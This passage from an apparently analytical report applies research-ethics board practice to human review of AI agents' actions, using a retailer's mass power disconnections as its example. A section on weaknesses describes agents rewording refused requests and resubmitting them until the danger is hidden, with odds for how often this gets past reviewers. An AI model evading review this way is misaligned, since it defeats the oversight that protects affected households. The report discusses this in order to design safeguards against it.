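- Novelty is how far the action differs from those that reviewers have already examined. Research rules test for this indirectly, because a minimal-risk study that is neither exempt nor on the federal list still goes to the full board.

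The following levels adapt the research scheme to these features.

| Level | Actions that belong there | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| No individual review | Trivial, reversible effects on outsiders, from a familiar kind of action | Sending a standard bill reminder |
| Quick review by one reviewer | Modest, reversible harm to a few outsiders, from a familiar kind of action | Ending one customer's payment plan |
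| Full board | Serious or lasting harm to anyone, modest harm to many people, or an unfamiliar action that could do more than trivial harm | Disconnecting 3,000 homes |
| Forbidden | Harm that no benefit to the principal could justify | Disconnecting a home on the medical register |

The worst feature should set the level, because an average, like the total score in Besanson's gates, could hide a single fatal danger.

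The 3,000 disconnections should go to the full board on every count. They could kill someone, which would be irreversible, they affect thousands of people, and a mass disconnection proposed by an agent is new. Disconnecting a single home is a harder case. Based on severity alone, it would go to the board, but in late 2025 about 54 homes a day in New South Wales were losing power for non-payment, too many for any committee to consider each one properly.

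One solution is to let safeguards lower the level of review. The HHS advisory committee took this approach to privacy in 2013, when it recommended ruling out expedited review where identifying people could damage their finances, jobs or reputation, unless protections reduced the risk to minimal. Likewise, a home might qualify for quick review once a technician had visited and the medical register showed no equipment there. The reviewer should see proof of the visit, because a retailer in a hurry could otherwise promise one to get the lower level.

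### When review is worth its cost

A calculation can test where the boundary between review levels should be. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is unacceptable, L the loss if an unacceptable action goes ahead, and r the share of unacceptable actions that the reviewer stops. On average, reviewing an action prevents a loss of p × r × L.

Every review also costs c, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay. Sometimes the reviewer makes a false refusal, stopping an action that was acceptable. If f is the share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly stops and B is the benefit of a good action, false refusals cost (1 − p) × f × B on average. Review pays when:

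p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is unacceptable, the reviewer stops 80% of bad actions and 2% of good ones, a review costs $100, and a good action is worth $1,000. The expected cost of reviewing an action is then about $120, made up of $100 for the review and $19.98 for the chance of stopping a good action. The expected benefit is 0.0008 × L, where L is the loss a bad action would cause. Review is therefore worth its cost when the possible loss is more than about $150,000.

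These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on some of them. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Review pays above a loss of about |
|---|---|
| None | $150,000 |
| One action in 100 is unacceptable | $15,000 |
| The reviewer stops only 20% of bad actions | $600,000 |
| A review costs $1 | $26,000 |
| The principal bears only a tenth of the loss | $1.5 million |

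Cheap AI reviewers would thus make review worthwhile for many more actions, but even a free reviewer would not be worth using when the potential loss is below about $25,000, because its false refusals would still cost $20 per action. As the price of review nears zero, making reviewers more accurate would help more than making them cheaper. Measured catch rates should replace the 80% assumed here.

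The last row gives the strongest reason to take the choice of level away from the principal. If the retailer bears a tenth of the loss and outsiders bear the rest, the retailer will find review worthwhile only for losses above $1.5 million. Between $150,000 and $1.5 million, review is worth the money for everyone taken together but not for the retailer, so even a retailer that is honest about the odds could choose too little review.

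The same method shows when to add a second reviewer. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires one only when an AI system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as an image of a face. The organisation using the system may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Legislators have postponed this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

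If two reviewers in the worked example made their mistakes independently and either could stop an action, together they would catch 96% of bad actions and wrongly stop almost 4% of good ones. Adding the second reviewer would be worth the money only when the possible loss is above about $750,000. Two people who read the same file tend to miss the same things, so the second reviewer would add less than these figures suggest. Both may also work for the organisation that wants to act, in which case adding the second would not make the review independent.

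In the retailer's case, suppose one home in 10,000 contains someone who would die from a disconnection and is not on the medical register. A list of 3,000 homes then has about a 26% chance of including at least one such home. If the board's review costs $5,000, the disconnections are worth $150,000 to the retailer, and reviewers are as accurate as before, review is worth its cost for any loss above about $35,000, which is less than any government's valuation of a life.

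On the same figures, the chance of a death in one home is only 0.01%, so a $5,000 board meeting about that home would be worth its cost only if the loss exceeded about $62 million. A $1 check of the home would be worth its cost if the loss exceeded about $25,000, assuming the disconnection was worth $50 to the retailer. The calculation therefore supports a cheap check on every home and a board review of the whole plan, provided that the cheap check can find people whom the register has missed. A phone call to the household might find them, but another search of the same register would not.

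The rule should be used only to decide whether an action gets reviewed. It adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them, so a reviewer who used it to approve actions could let the retailer's income outweigh a tenant's life. It also depends on an estimate of p, which is least reliable for the unfamiliar actions that most need review. And it leaves out two benefits of review: a reviewer can often repair a bad plan instead of stopping it, and a principal who expects review may propose fewer bad plans.

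### Who assigns the level

In American research, the government writes the list of studies eligible for expedited review, after consulting other departments and the public. A board member then judges whether a particular study exceeds minimal risk. Department heads make the final judgement on whether the Common Rule covers an activity, and they can stop a board from using expedited review. The researcher does not make the final decision at any of these steps.

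A scheme for agents could divide the work in the same way. A regulator would define the levels, an independent classifier would apply them to each action, and the principal could move an action to a stricter level but not a looser one. A program might classify the clear cases and a person the rest. HHS must reconsider its list of studies eligible for expedited review at least every eight years. That would be far too slow for agents, because their abilities change within months.

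The classifier should examine the exact command and the people it affects, because an agent's own description of an action may leave out details that would raise the review level. It should also count related actions together, so that splitting a large batch into small ones does not lower the level.

People may never notice an action that the classifier wrongly places in the lowest level, while one it wrongly sends to the board takes up a meeting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing human oversight by planting known bad actions among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. The same test would work for the classifier if the planted actions looked routine.

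Workload can also distort the levels, because the easiest way to shorten a growing queue is to decide that fewer actions need review. The Australian framework recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance, with separate limits for different levels of risk, and monitoring figures such as the age of the queue and the time spent on each decision. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. A regulator would need to enforce such limits, since all these remedies cost the principal money. The framework also suggests keeping some decisions for people so that they do not lose the skill of making them.

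### Emergencies

Waiting for review can be dangerous. In the worked example, if the delay causes $10,000 of expected harm, review is worthwhile only for losses above about $12.6 million. A fixed requirement for prior approval would then make outsiders less safe.

The Common Rule's exception for immediate hazards lets a researcher change an approved study without waiting for approval. It does not let a researcher start an unapproved study because time is short, and it does not cover threats to the researcher's budget.

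An emergency rule for agents could have the same limits. It would let an agent act without review only when a hazard threatens people or essential services and the action would reduce that hazard. The agent could cut power to a home to prevent a fire if the smart meter was overheating, but it would still need review before disconnecting debtors, even if the retailer needed cash by Friday.

Cyber defence is more difficult because the response may hurt outsiders too. Suppose an agent finds an intruder in a hospital's network. Taking one office computer offline is easy to reverse and endangers nobody. Shutting down the medication records might stop the intruder sooner, but nurses could then give patients the wrong dose. The hospital and its reviewers could decide beforehand that the agent may isolate office computers immediately but must call the duty doctor before it touches the medication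 records.

A reviewer should examine every emergency action soon afterwards, starting with whether there was an emergency. Otherwise, principals would have a reason to describe ordinary work as urgent. A retailer whose agent declares an emergency every week should lose the exception.

### Standing approval for classes of action

Most actions that need review will resemble earlier ones, so a board can approve a whole class of them in advance. The Common Rule lets a department head waive some or all of its requirements for a class of research. The replacement procedures must be consistent with the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of ethical principles for research on people. The department must also publish a notice giving the waiver's conditions and justification.

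*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that risk assessors usually approve a system after listing what it will do, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do. Many agents therefore never get beyond the experimental stage. The framework suggests that assessors could approve the agent's plans instead of the agent itself.

For the retailer, a board might approve up to 50 disconnections a day for a year. Each home would need a recent visit, a successful phone call and a check of the medical register on the day of disconnection. The approval would lapse at once if anyone suffered serious harm. At 50 a day, disconnecting the 3,000 homes would take 60 days, so a fault in the method could be discovered while most of the households still had power. Minor changes could go to a single reviewer, as they do in research. Replacing the AI model or the source of medical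 data should not count as minor, because either could change which homes the agent selects.

The system must check the approval again before every action. The Australian framework gives the example of a company that lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. A retailer's agent that checked its standing approval only on Monday could also keep disconnecting homes after the board withdrew the approval on Tuesday.

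Another option in the framework is to give an agent more freedom as it does good work, somewhat like an apprentice. The framework includes the caveat that this comparison is imperfect, because nobody can hold an AI system answerable as they could an employee. It also takes many actions to establish a good record. If one action in 1,000 is unacceptable, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 will be. It takes about 3,000 actions, all of them acceptable, to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Even this assumes that later actions resemble the earlier ones and that somebody would have noticed any harm.

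### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is a delay during which people can stop an action or withdraw from it. It could replace some reviews because it requires few resources and lets people object if they know something a reviewer does not. For example, a household knows whether someone in it uses an oxygen machine, even if the register is out of date.

The Australian framework includes both a clearance period before a transaction completes and cancellation windows, which let the parties unwind a deal afterwards. A cancellation window works for a purchase that the buyer can return, but it can't undo the harm from a disconnection that has already stopped a medical device or a private message that thousands of people have read. Actions that could cause this kind of harm need a delay before they take effect.

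The framework also proposes using compulsory delays to steady markets. If many customers' agents switch energy retailer whenever a price changes, and retailers then change their prices again, the market may swing back and forth. Slowing each switch gives companies and regulators time to respond. This protects outsiders as a group without the need to consult them, but it does not help a particular household that has a reason to object.

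For a cooling-off period to replace review, the household must know about the action and be able to stop it easily. The retailer could send notice ten days before a disconnection and suspend it if anyone in the home replied that it would be dangerous. Some people would not reply because they were ill, could not read the notice or had stopped opening letters about debt. These are often the people a disconnection would hurt most, so the retailer could not treat silence as agreement. A cooling-off period can safely replace review only where a person who misses the notice would suffer little. For disconnections, it works better as an extra source of information. The retailer would refer the case to a reviewer if anyone objected and send a technician to the door if no one replied.

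## What studies of research ethics boards found about consistency, delay and protection

The worked example for agents assumed that a reviewer stops 80% of unacceptable actions. Nobody has an equivalent figure for research ethics boards, although American law has required them for some research since 1974. Researchers have mostly studied whether boards agree with one another and how long they take, which are easier to observe. Agreement matters in the retailer's case too, because if two competent boards would reach opposite decisions about the 3,000 disconnections, the households' safety would depend on which board reviewed them.

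### Several boards, one study

In England, the Health Research Authority oversees 67 research ethics committees and sometimes sends the same application to many of them. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes from two of these exercises. They also analysed a third, in which a research team applied to 12 committees without revealing that it was studying their decisions.

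| Study under review | Committees | Decisions | Chance that two committees picked at random disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for repeated urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 51% |
| A sleep box for newborns who share their parents' bed | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 39% |
| Two ways of managing blood transfusions in premature babies | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 41% |

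A provisional opinion means the committee wants changes or more information before it gives a final answer. The first two exercises probably overstate the disagreement, because the committees could not question the researchers and knew the review was an exercise. In the third, one committee approved the trial immediately, one refused it, and ten asked for a written response. Eight of those ten then approved it.

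The committees had a clear ethical disagreement over the transfusion trial. All three that refused it objected to its opt-out consent, under which the researchers would enrol a baby unless the parents said no. The herbal medicine decisions are harder to explain, because the minutes do not show why six committees refused the trial when others had similar discussions and asked only for changes.

The committees differed even more in what they discussed. Together they raised 130 themes about the herbal medicine trial, but only eight came up in more than half of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe gave each committee a consistency score, the share of its themes that more than half of the committees raised. Two committees scored 0.14, because only 5 of their 35 themes were that common. The averages for the three exercises were 0.23, 0.35 and 0.32, and only one of the 47 reviews scored above 0.5.

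A committee can score low because it noticed a real problem that the others missed. If only one of the twenty committees had noticed that the sleep box could tip over, raising the point would have lowered its score but made its review the most useful. But most of the less common themes in the herbal medicine exercise were administrative, such as the wording of information sheets.

Boards also split over a European study of how genes affect the outcome of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Tridente, Holloway and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study*, tracked one protocol through 18 countries. Fourteen countries approved it at every participating hospital, though Austria allowed only patients able to consent, a severe restriction for a study of the critically ill. Portugal refused it, mainly over the commercial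 use of tissue and genetic data. In Germany, Italy and Israel, some local committees approved it and others refused.

National laws explain some of the differences between countries, but committees also disagreed within Italy, where only 14 of the 22 willing intensive care units got approval. Some Italian committees objected to taking blood from unconscious patients or doing genetic research on people who could not consent, while others accepted the same procedures under the same law.

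### Agreement beyond chance

Two boards that approve most of what they see will often agree even if each decides by lottery. Suppose each board approves 80% of protocols at random. Both will approve 64% of them (0.8 × 0.8) and both will refuse 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on 68% by chance. A statistic called kappa measures how far real agreement exceeds this level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

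Kappa is 1 when the boards always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. If the two boards agree on 75% of protocols and would agree on 68% by chance, kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22.

Two boards can agree on 75% of protocols yet disagree on most of those that either one refuses, which is a problem for people who need protection. Out of 200 protocols, each board refuses 40, but only 15 are refused by both. The second board therefore approves 25 of the 40 protocols that the first would have stopped.

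Raw agreement is even less informative when committees approve almost every proposal. According to RAPS's *Animal research oversight in need of reform*, American committees that review animal experiments approve an average of 98% of proposals from their own institutions. Two committees with that approval rate would agree 96% of the time by chance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it can't be usefully calculated from the British exercises because it requires a range of protocols and each exercise used a single study.

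In *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) tested whether animal committees agreed more often than chance would predict. Each of 50 randomly sampled American committees supplied three protocols it had recently reviewed, and another committee reviewed them again. Across the 150 protocols, the first and second decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved a proposal, the other usually approved it. The result was the same for painful or terminal experiments, according to a passage quoted in *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*.

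*Animal Welfare* (2001) noted in its *Reports and comments* that the second committees tended to be harsher, which explains part of the result but not all of it. The study is also old, and it concerned animals. The use of animals makes it more relevant to AI agents in one respect, because the animals, like the retailer's households, had not consented to the risk.

*Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) reports that Plous and Herzog found significant disagreement among reviewers on every aspect of the protocols except the pain the animals would probably feel, which reviewers had detailed criteria for classifying. It also describes a 1989 study by Rebecca Dresser in which 32 committees reviewed four invented protocols. The committees mostly agreed on the need to reduce pain and distress but agreed less about whether using animals was justified.

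A regulator could therefore make reviewers of agents more consistent by giving them a detailed scale of harm. The scale might put any loss of power to a home where someone uses a breathing machine in the highest category. Reviewers would probably still disagree about how much danger an electricity retailer may impose to collect its debts.

### When disagreement is reasonable

On one view, some disagreement between boards is a normal result of ethical judgement, because sensible people can weigh the same risks and benefits differently. Trace and Kolstoe accept that some disagreement is probably inevitable and say that nobody has established how much is acceptable. They think that writers who want boards only to apply written codes consistently ask too little, because new research raises ethical problems that boards have to work out for themselves.

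This defence applies to the dispute over opt-out consent, where the committees understood the proposal and disagreed about a principle, but not to another dispute in the herbal medicine exercise, where committees interpreted the word "storage" in the Human Tissue Act differently. Every committee should interpret the law the same way, and the Health Research Authority could settle the question with a ruling.

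Even reasonable disagreement between boards leaves some people less protected than others. If one board lets the retailer disconnect homes after a phone call and another requires a visit, a household's safety will depend on its address. A regulator could reduce these differences by publishing each board's decisions and reasons, so that a board departing from an earlier decision would have to explain why.

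### Time spent deciding and time spent on paperwork

An English research ethics committee meets about once a month and gives each study roughly 45 minutes. Researchers can still wait months for permission, because they have to prepare the application, wait for the meeting, answer questions and often get approval from other offices.

The Canadian Perinatal Network applied to 16 hospitals for approval when it set up a database of anonymised hospital records about women at risk of giving birth very early. *Ethics review as a component of institutional approval* (Ezzat, Ross and colleagues, 2010) reports that the median time to approval was 42 days, with a range of 4 to 443. The median was 33 days for the ten boards that had no questions and 178 days for the six that asked for more information.

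Some questions concerned privacy, the project's main risk. Others concerned missing signatures, spelling in a leaflet and whether a research assistant's salary was high enough. One board raised a new issue each time the researchers resolved the last one, so they had to write six responses. All 16 hospitals eventually accepted the protocol without substantive changes.

The boards caused only part of the delay. One hospital took 251 days, with 54 spent on ethics review and 197 on the hospital's own approval. At two others, the IT department held up the database over privacy concerns that the board had already dealt with, in one case for seven months. Ezzat and colleagues could not determine how much of the total delay came from ethics review, but their examples suggest that a faster board would have solved only part of the problem.

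In *Clinical governance and research ethics as barriers*, van Teijlingen, Douglas and Torrance (2008) describe seeking approval for a British survey of how doctors and nurses advised patients about exercise. They filled in a 68-page form, and the main committee approved the study within six weeks without changes. Getting clearance from four local committees as well brought the total to five months. The local committees were supposed to consider only local circumstances, but one reopened the question of confidentiality. The paper also cites a research group that spent 44.5 hours on one ethics application, at an estimated cost of £850.

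In the European sepsis study, the median time to a decision, including all necessary permissions, was 1.5 months. Half of the countries finished within a month, six took more than six months, and Hungary took two years, which was too late to recruit hospitals there. If the slower countries had matched the faster ones, the study would have gained a combined 74 months of recruitment across all countries in its first two years.

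Review can become quicker once boards know a project. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* (McCausland, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) describes a long-running Irish study of ageing in people with intellectual disabilities. Approval from 45 local boards took 18 months in the first round. By the third round it took six months, because many boards accepted the host university's approval and a letter explaining what had changed. In the fourth round, most of the 48 boards approved the study within 13 weeks. Six took between 21 and 47 weeks, and the extra time led to no changes in the protocol.

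A review that changes nothing can still be worthwhile, just as a medical scan that finds no tumour can be. This argument is strong for the first board that reads a protocol, but much weaker for the forty-eighth board that reads the same one.

### The case against slow boards

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports a more extreme case from its field research. A project on a rare disease needed only samples that a biobank already held, which would normally qualify it for a quick review or an exemption. Approval took two and a half years. The university made the researchers use its own application writer, who took six months to draft the application, which then went through rounds of contradictory edits. IFP later described the project to an independent board, which estimated that its own review would have taken about a week.

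The case shows how badly the process can go wrong, but IFP relied partly on informal interviews and cannot say how common such delays are. IFP also argues that slow review can cause deaths by delaying useful treatments. It cites an estimate that delays to ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments published in 1988, caused several thousand deaths. The harm from such delays is real, but estimates of its size are uncertain because they depend on how quickly doctors would have adopted the treatment if the results had come out sooner.

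Morris, Jussim and colleagues argue in *Science Is the Thing* (2025) that American boards now do more harm to science than good for participants. The four authors, who include Sally Satel of the American Enterprise Institute, draw mainly on their own experience. One wanted to study students who had been struck by lightning on a hiking trip, to test whether lightning permanently changes how nerves conduct signals. The students would be on campus only briefly, and approval never came. Another planned to be the first subject in a brain-scanning experiment while a class watched. The board asked how he would obtain consent from himself, and its approval arrived after the term had ended.

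These cases cannot show how often boards obstruct good research, because the authors chose them to illustrate the problem. Several also involve people who wanted to accept a risk to themselves. A board needs a good reason to override an informed volunteer's choice, but the households never chose their risk. This part of the critique is therefore a weak argument against reviewing actions that endanger outsiders.

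Morris and colleagues would require boards to finish within three weeks, sign their comments and publish yearly figures on their speed. A deadline would suit most of the retailer's work, as long as a missed deadline did not count as approval. Otherwise, the retailer could get its plans approved by sending more cases than the board could read.

They also cite an experiment by Levari and colleagues (2018) that suggests why boards might become stricter over time. The experimenters gave mock review boards invented proposals and gradually reduced the share that were unethical. The reviewers kept flagging about the same percentage, apparently because they widened their idea of what was unethical. As researchers learn to avoid serious faults, real boards could do the same and spend more time on trivial ones.

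### One board for many sites

Letting one board decide for every site avoids duplicated review. The Common Rule now requires this for most research that a federal department conducts or supports at more than one American institution. According to *Requirements and special considerations for drug trials with children across six jurisdictions* (2025), the requirement covers the American part of a study and has some exceptions. It took effect in January 2020. *Ten years of Central IRB review* (2026) reports that the National Institutes of Health had introduced its own version in 2018 and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed one in 2022 for the research it regulates.

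In July 2026, the single-board rule still did not cover company trials regulated by the FDA, according to *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026), which describes such trials as the majority of clinical research. The article also cites studies in which the rule moved the burden elsewhere or increased it.

Single review has been faster in some cases. IFP reports that in INVESTED, a trial of flu vaccines for people with heart disease, sites that handed over their review got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days at the other sites. The sites that handed over their review also had higher costs and more administrative work at first, and some repeated parts of the review locally after agreeing not to. In the sepsis study, approval took a median of one month in countries with a central process and two months in the others, a difference that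 could be due to chance.

*A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research* (2026) reports that there is still too little evidence to compare the quality or efficiency of single and local review. Support for local review was nevertheless low in *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* (2026), a survey of people with experience of such trials. Only 21% of 106 researchers and 31% of 136 committee members supported separate local review at each site. The survey recruited through professional networks, so it may not represent Indian researchers in general.

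Removing duplicate reviews also removes chances to catch a mistake. Suppose a dangerous trial is due to run at ten hospitals and each board has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. If ten boards decide independently, the trial will go ahead at two hospitals on average. If one board decides for all ten hospitals, there is an 80% chance that the trial runs at none of them and a 20% chance that it runs at all of them. The average is the same, but with ten boards at least one will almost certainly object, and the others could learn of the danger from its objection.

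That benefit depends on boards sharing their findings with one another. In the Canadian study, only 3 of the 15 application forms included a question about review by another board. A single board might keep most of the protection without the repeated paperwork if local staff had a good way to report concerns to it. For the retailer's disconnections, one board could judge the plan while local health services reported residents missing from the medical register.

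### Whether boards prevent harm

The strongest evidence on research ethics boards concerns how they work, and very little of it addresses whether they keep people safe. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that the two federal agencies overseeing about 2,300 American boards had never assessed how effectively the boards protect research subjects.

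The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) and the FDA inspect boards to check whether they follow the regulations. A board could follow them and keep perfect minutes but still approve dangerous studies. OHRP aimed to make only three or four routine inspections a year, while the FDA averaged 133 inspections of all kinds.

GAO gives several reasons why nobody has properly measured how well boards protect participants. No validated measure exists, and there is little money to develop one. Researchers, institutions and sponsors also protect participants, so it is hard to isolate a board's effect. When officials revised the Common Rule, they considered a national database of adverse events (medical problems that participants have during a study). They dropped the idea after many people objected that the studies would be too varied to compare. For example, a board that reviews cancer trials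 will see more deaths than one that reviews questionnaires, however careful it is.

GAO recommended that the agencies consult experts and adopt measures of effectiveness where appropriate. According to HHS, its advisory committee responded in October 2023 by calling for grants to study how to measure effectiveness. The agencies held further meetings, including a public panel in October 2024 on four possible approaches. GAO now lists the recommendation as implemented, although HHS has not adopted any new measure.

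Some indirect evidence suggests that review improves studies. Varga describes research on Swedish animal ethics committees between 1989 and 2000, which found that about 18% of applications were approved only after changes, most of them aimed at reducing the animals' suffering. Some of the projects had passed an earlier review and were up for renewal, so the committees were still finding improvements. The research did not measure whether the animals suffered less, and Varga proposes measuring this directly.

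A research ethics committee had approved the 2006 drug trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London in which six healthy volunteers suffered serious side effects. This shows that approval does not guarantee safety, but one case is not enough to estimate how often boards miss a danger or how many other disasters they have prevented.

Good safety records are just as hard to interpret. Between 1980 and 2021, more than 15,000 people took part in challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, without a recorded death. Morris and colleagues cite this as evidence that such trials are safe, but it might equally mean that researchers and reviewers had screened out the dangerous ones. Only a comparison with similar trials that had no review could distinguish between the two explanations.

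Approval rates also cannot settle whether review works. Critics of animal committees take a high approval rate as a sign that it does not, while others reply that there is no correct proportion of proposals to reject. A board may also deter people from proposing bad studies. Suppose researchers would have proposed 100 dangerous studies without a board, but abandon 90 because they expect review. If the board refuses 8 of the remaining 10, it has prevented 98 dangerous studies, but its records contain only 8 refusals.

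It is plausible to answer critics by saying that review deters bad studies, but this claim needs evidence. Otherwise it could excuse a board that never refuses anything. Review may also deter good studies. Approval figures omit both the bad studies that are never submitted and the useful projects that researchers give up because the application would take too long.

Research ethics boards may still protect people, but without outcome measures, regulators cannot tell whether faster review makes boards less protective or stricter review makes anyone safer. Delays are easy to count, so arguments about reform tend to weigh measured delays against an unmeasured benefit. Research boards offer a tested procedure for asking about risk, but regulators cannot determine from their record how much harm a similar board for AI agents would prevent.

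### Which weaknesses would carry over to AI agents

Reviews of AI agents' actions would also be inconsistent, and the inconsistency would be more dangerous because an agent could reword a rejected request and resubmit it within seconds, whereas a researcher may have to complete another long form and wait weeks. If a reviewer has a 20% chance of approving a bad action each time and decides independently each time, the action has a 67% chance of getting through within five attempts and an 89% chance within ten.

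Real decisions would not be fully independent, since a reviewer who spots a danger once will probably spot it again. But an agent that keeps trying until its task succeeds could still find a description that hides the danger, even without intending to deceive.

A refusal should therefore apply to the action and the people it affects, however the agent words its request. Any later request should go back to the same reviewer, along with the earlier refusal and a list of what has changed. The reviewer should look again if the retailer's agent has removed every home with medical equipment from the request, but the refusal should stand without another review if the agent has only changed "disconnect" to "suspend service".

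Quick resubmission also gives reviewers less reason to approve a doubtful plan. Changing a clinical trial can take months, but an agent can revise a list of homes in minutes, so asking for a safer plan delays the principal much less than a research board's request would delay a researcher.

Reviewing AI agents' actions need not involve most of the paperwork. An agent could complete 16 different application forms almost instantly, and a review system could send the same evidence to everyone who needs it. But people would still need time to judge each case. At 45 minutes a case, a board would need more than 40 hours to review the 54 or so home disconnections that happen each day in New South Wales. Agents could even make the problem worse by quickly producing long applications that take people hours to read.

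Duplicate approvals could also return if the retailer, the meter company and the regulator each checked the whole plan. At the Canadian hospitals, nobody had clearly divided the work, so IT departments reopened questions that a board had settled. The retailer's reviewers could avoid this by making one of them responsible for household safety and requiring the others to accept that reviewer's decision unless they had new facts.

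Like the mock boards, human reviewers of agents may widen their idea of a bad action when serious ones become rarer. A regulator could test for this by giving reviewers the same set of old cases every few months and checking whether their decisions had changed.

Of these weaknesses, the lack of outcome measures would be the easiest for reviewers of AI agents to avoid. A regulator could send the same proposed actions to several reviewers, include some known to be bad, and measure the reviewers' agreement with kappa. It could randomly choose which low-risk actions to review, then compare complaints about the reviewed and unreviewed ones. To test for deterrence, it could tell some agents in a simulation that a reviewer will check their plans and compare what the agents propose. But the retailer's records would show only that a meter had switched off, so someone would still have to ask the households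 what happened next.

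## Who sits on a board, who pays it, and how it stays independent

Careless reviewers would sometimes stop a harmless disconnection and sometimes approve a deadly one. Reviewers who depended on the retailer would mostly err in its favour. The Common Rule guards against this bias partly by regulating who may sit on a research ethics board.

### What the membership rules would mean for agents

The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires a board to have at least five members with varying backgrounds, including at least one concerned mainly with science and at least one concerned mainly with something else. UAMS's *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*, from a medical university in Arkansas, explains that the regulation lets a board meet without its chair but not without a nonscientist.

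On a board that reviews agents' actions, the lay member would be someone who neither builds software nor sells electricity. An engineer can check that the command goes to the right 3,000 meters, and an energy manager can check the debts. A lay member is more likely to ask how a family with a newborn would get through the first night without power.

Under the wording in FindLaw's *IRB membership*, the outside member of a board may not work for the institution or have a close relative there. The other four members of a five-person board may all work for the university whose research they review. If the retailer copied this rule, four employees could outvote the only outsider. University staff often have little to gain from a colleague's study, but the retailer's staff depend on the company that wants the money, so everyone who votes on the retailer's plans should come from outside it.

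A small board is also easy to win over. A five-member board can meet with three members, and two of those three can approve a study. An 11-member board needs at least six members to meet, and four of those six can approve. Requiring a majority of all members, present or not, would raise the votes needed to three and six.

Members with a conflicting interest in a project may not take part in its review, except to provide information the board requests. This is stricter than taking away their vote, because someone who cannot vote can still persuade the others. The rule cannot treat working for the institution as a conflict in itself, because most university boards would then have too few members. A board that reviews agents' actions should treat working for the company that runs the agent as a conflict. The retailer's engineer, for example, could explain how quickly the power can come back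 on and then leave the room. An AI reviewer made by the same company as the agent would raise a similar problem.

### Experts, representatives and professional reviewers

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out an AI developer's choices about the board's duties, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. They expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. The retailer's board would also need to know about medical equipment in the home. The Common Rule lets boards invite specialists who advise without voting, which would suit a question that came up only twice a year. If most cases involved a danger to health, a doctor or nurse should be a full member.

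Schuett and colleagues also want boards to represent historically marginalised communities, and they argue that diverse members are more likely to notice unfamiliar risks. A debt adviser or someone from a patients' group could represent the households. A debtor whose own home was on the list would have a conflict of interest, so they could give evidence but not sit on the board. A representative could tell the board what usually happens after the power goes off, but couldn't consent to a disconnection on behalf of 3,000 households. The board should publish any dissent by that member, because the retailer could otherwise cite the member's presence as proof that the households' side had agreed.

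Part-time members cannot review many cases. Axon, which makes Tasers, held two official ethics board meetings a year and paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. Reviewing the actions of AI agents would require people who read cases every day, probably as their job. Their income would then depend on whoever paid for the reviews.

### An undercover test of commercial boards

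A principal can capture a board by paying it, choosing it or controlling what it sees. Commercial research boards are exposed to all three, because the client pays for the review, can choose another board next time, and writes the protocol the board reviews.

GAO tested commercial boards between January 2008 and March 2009. Its investigators invented a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery, according to *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz's (2009) testimony to Congress. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent its protocol to three real boards, chosen because they required little initial paperwork.

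One board asked for a consent form that a ten-year-old could read, then voted 7–0 to approve the study. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The board had accepted a false statement that the FDA had cleared the device, though a search of the FDA's online database would have found no clearance. The board also never saw the animal tests mentioned in the protocol.

The other two boards objected so thoroughly that GAO withdrew the protocol. One asked for the animal results, and a member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The test shows that an applicant willing to try three boards could find a lenient one, but not how common lenient boards are, because it covered only three and none were chosen at random.

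GAO also set up a fake board, which used a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. HHS registered the fake board and then accepted it as the reviewer for GAO's fake device company. Three HHS employees were handling about 600 registrations and applications a month, and officials said they did not check whether the information was true. A principal could thus have created its own reviewer and obtained a federal registration number that made it look legitimate.

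If a regulator let energy retailers hire any registered board, it would have to inspect the boards, because a register that lists only names and addresses would not protect households.

### The commercial boards' defence

BioWorld identified the approving board as Coast IRB. Its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told BioWorld that the study had looked low-risk and that boards had no duty to check applicants' credentials. None of the three boards questioned the fake researcher's medical licence, which supports his point about credentials, but the other two found the danger by reading the protocol and asking for evidence. Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009) carried a statement in which Coast added that no actual client had ever defrauded it, though a board that did not check its clients' claims would have had trouble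 detecting fraud.

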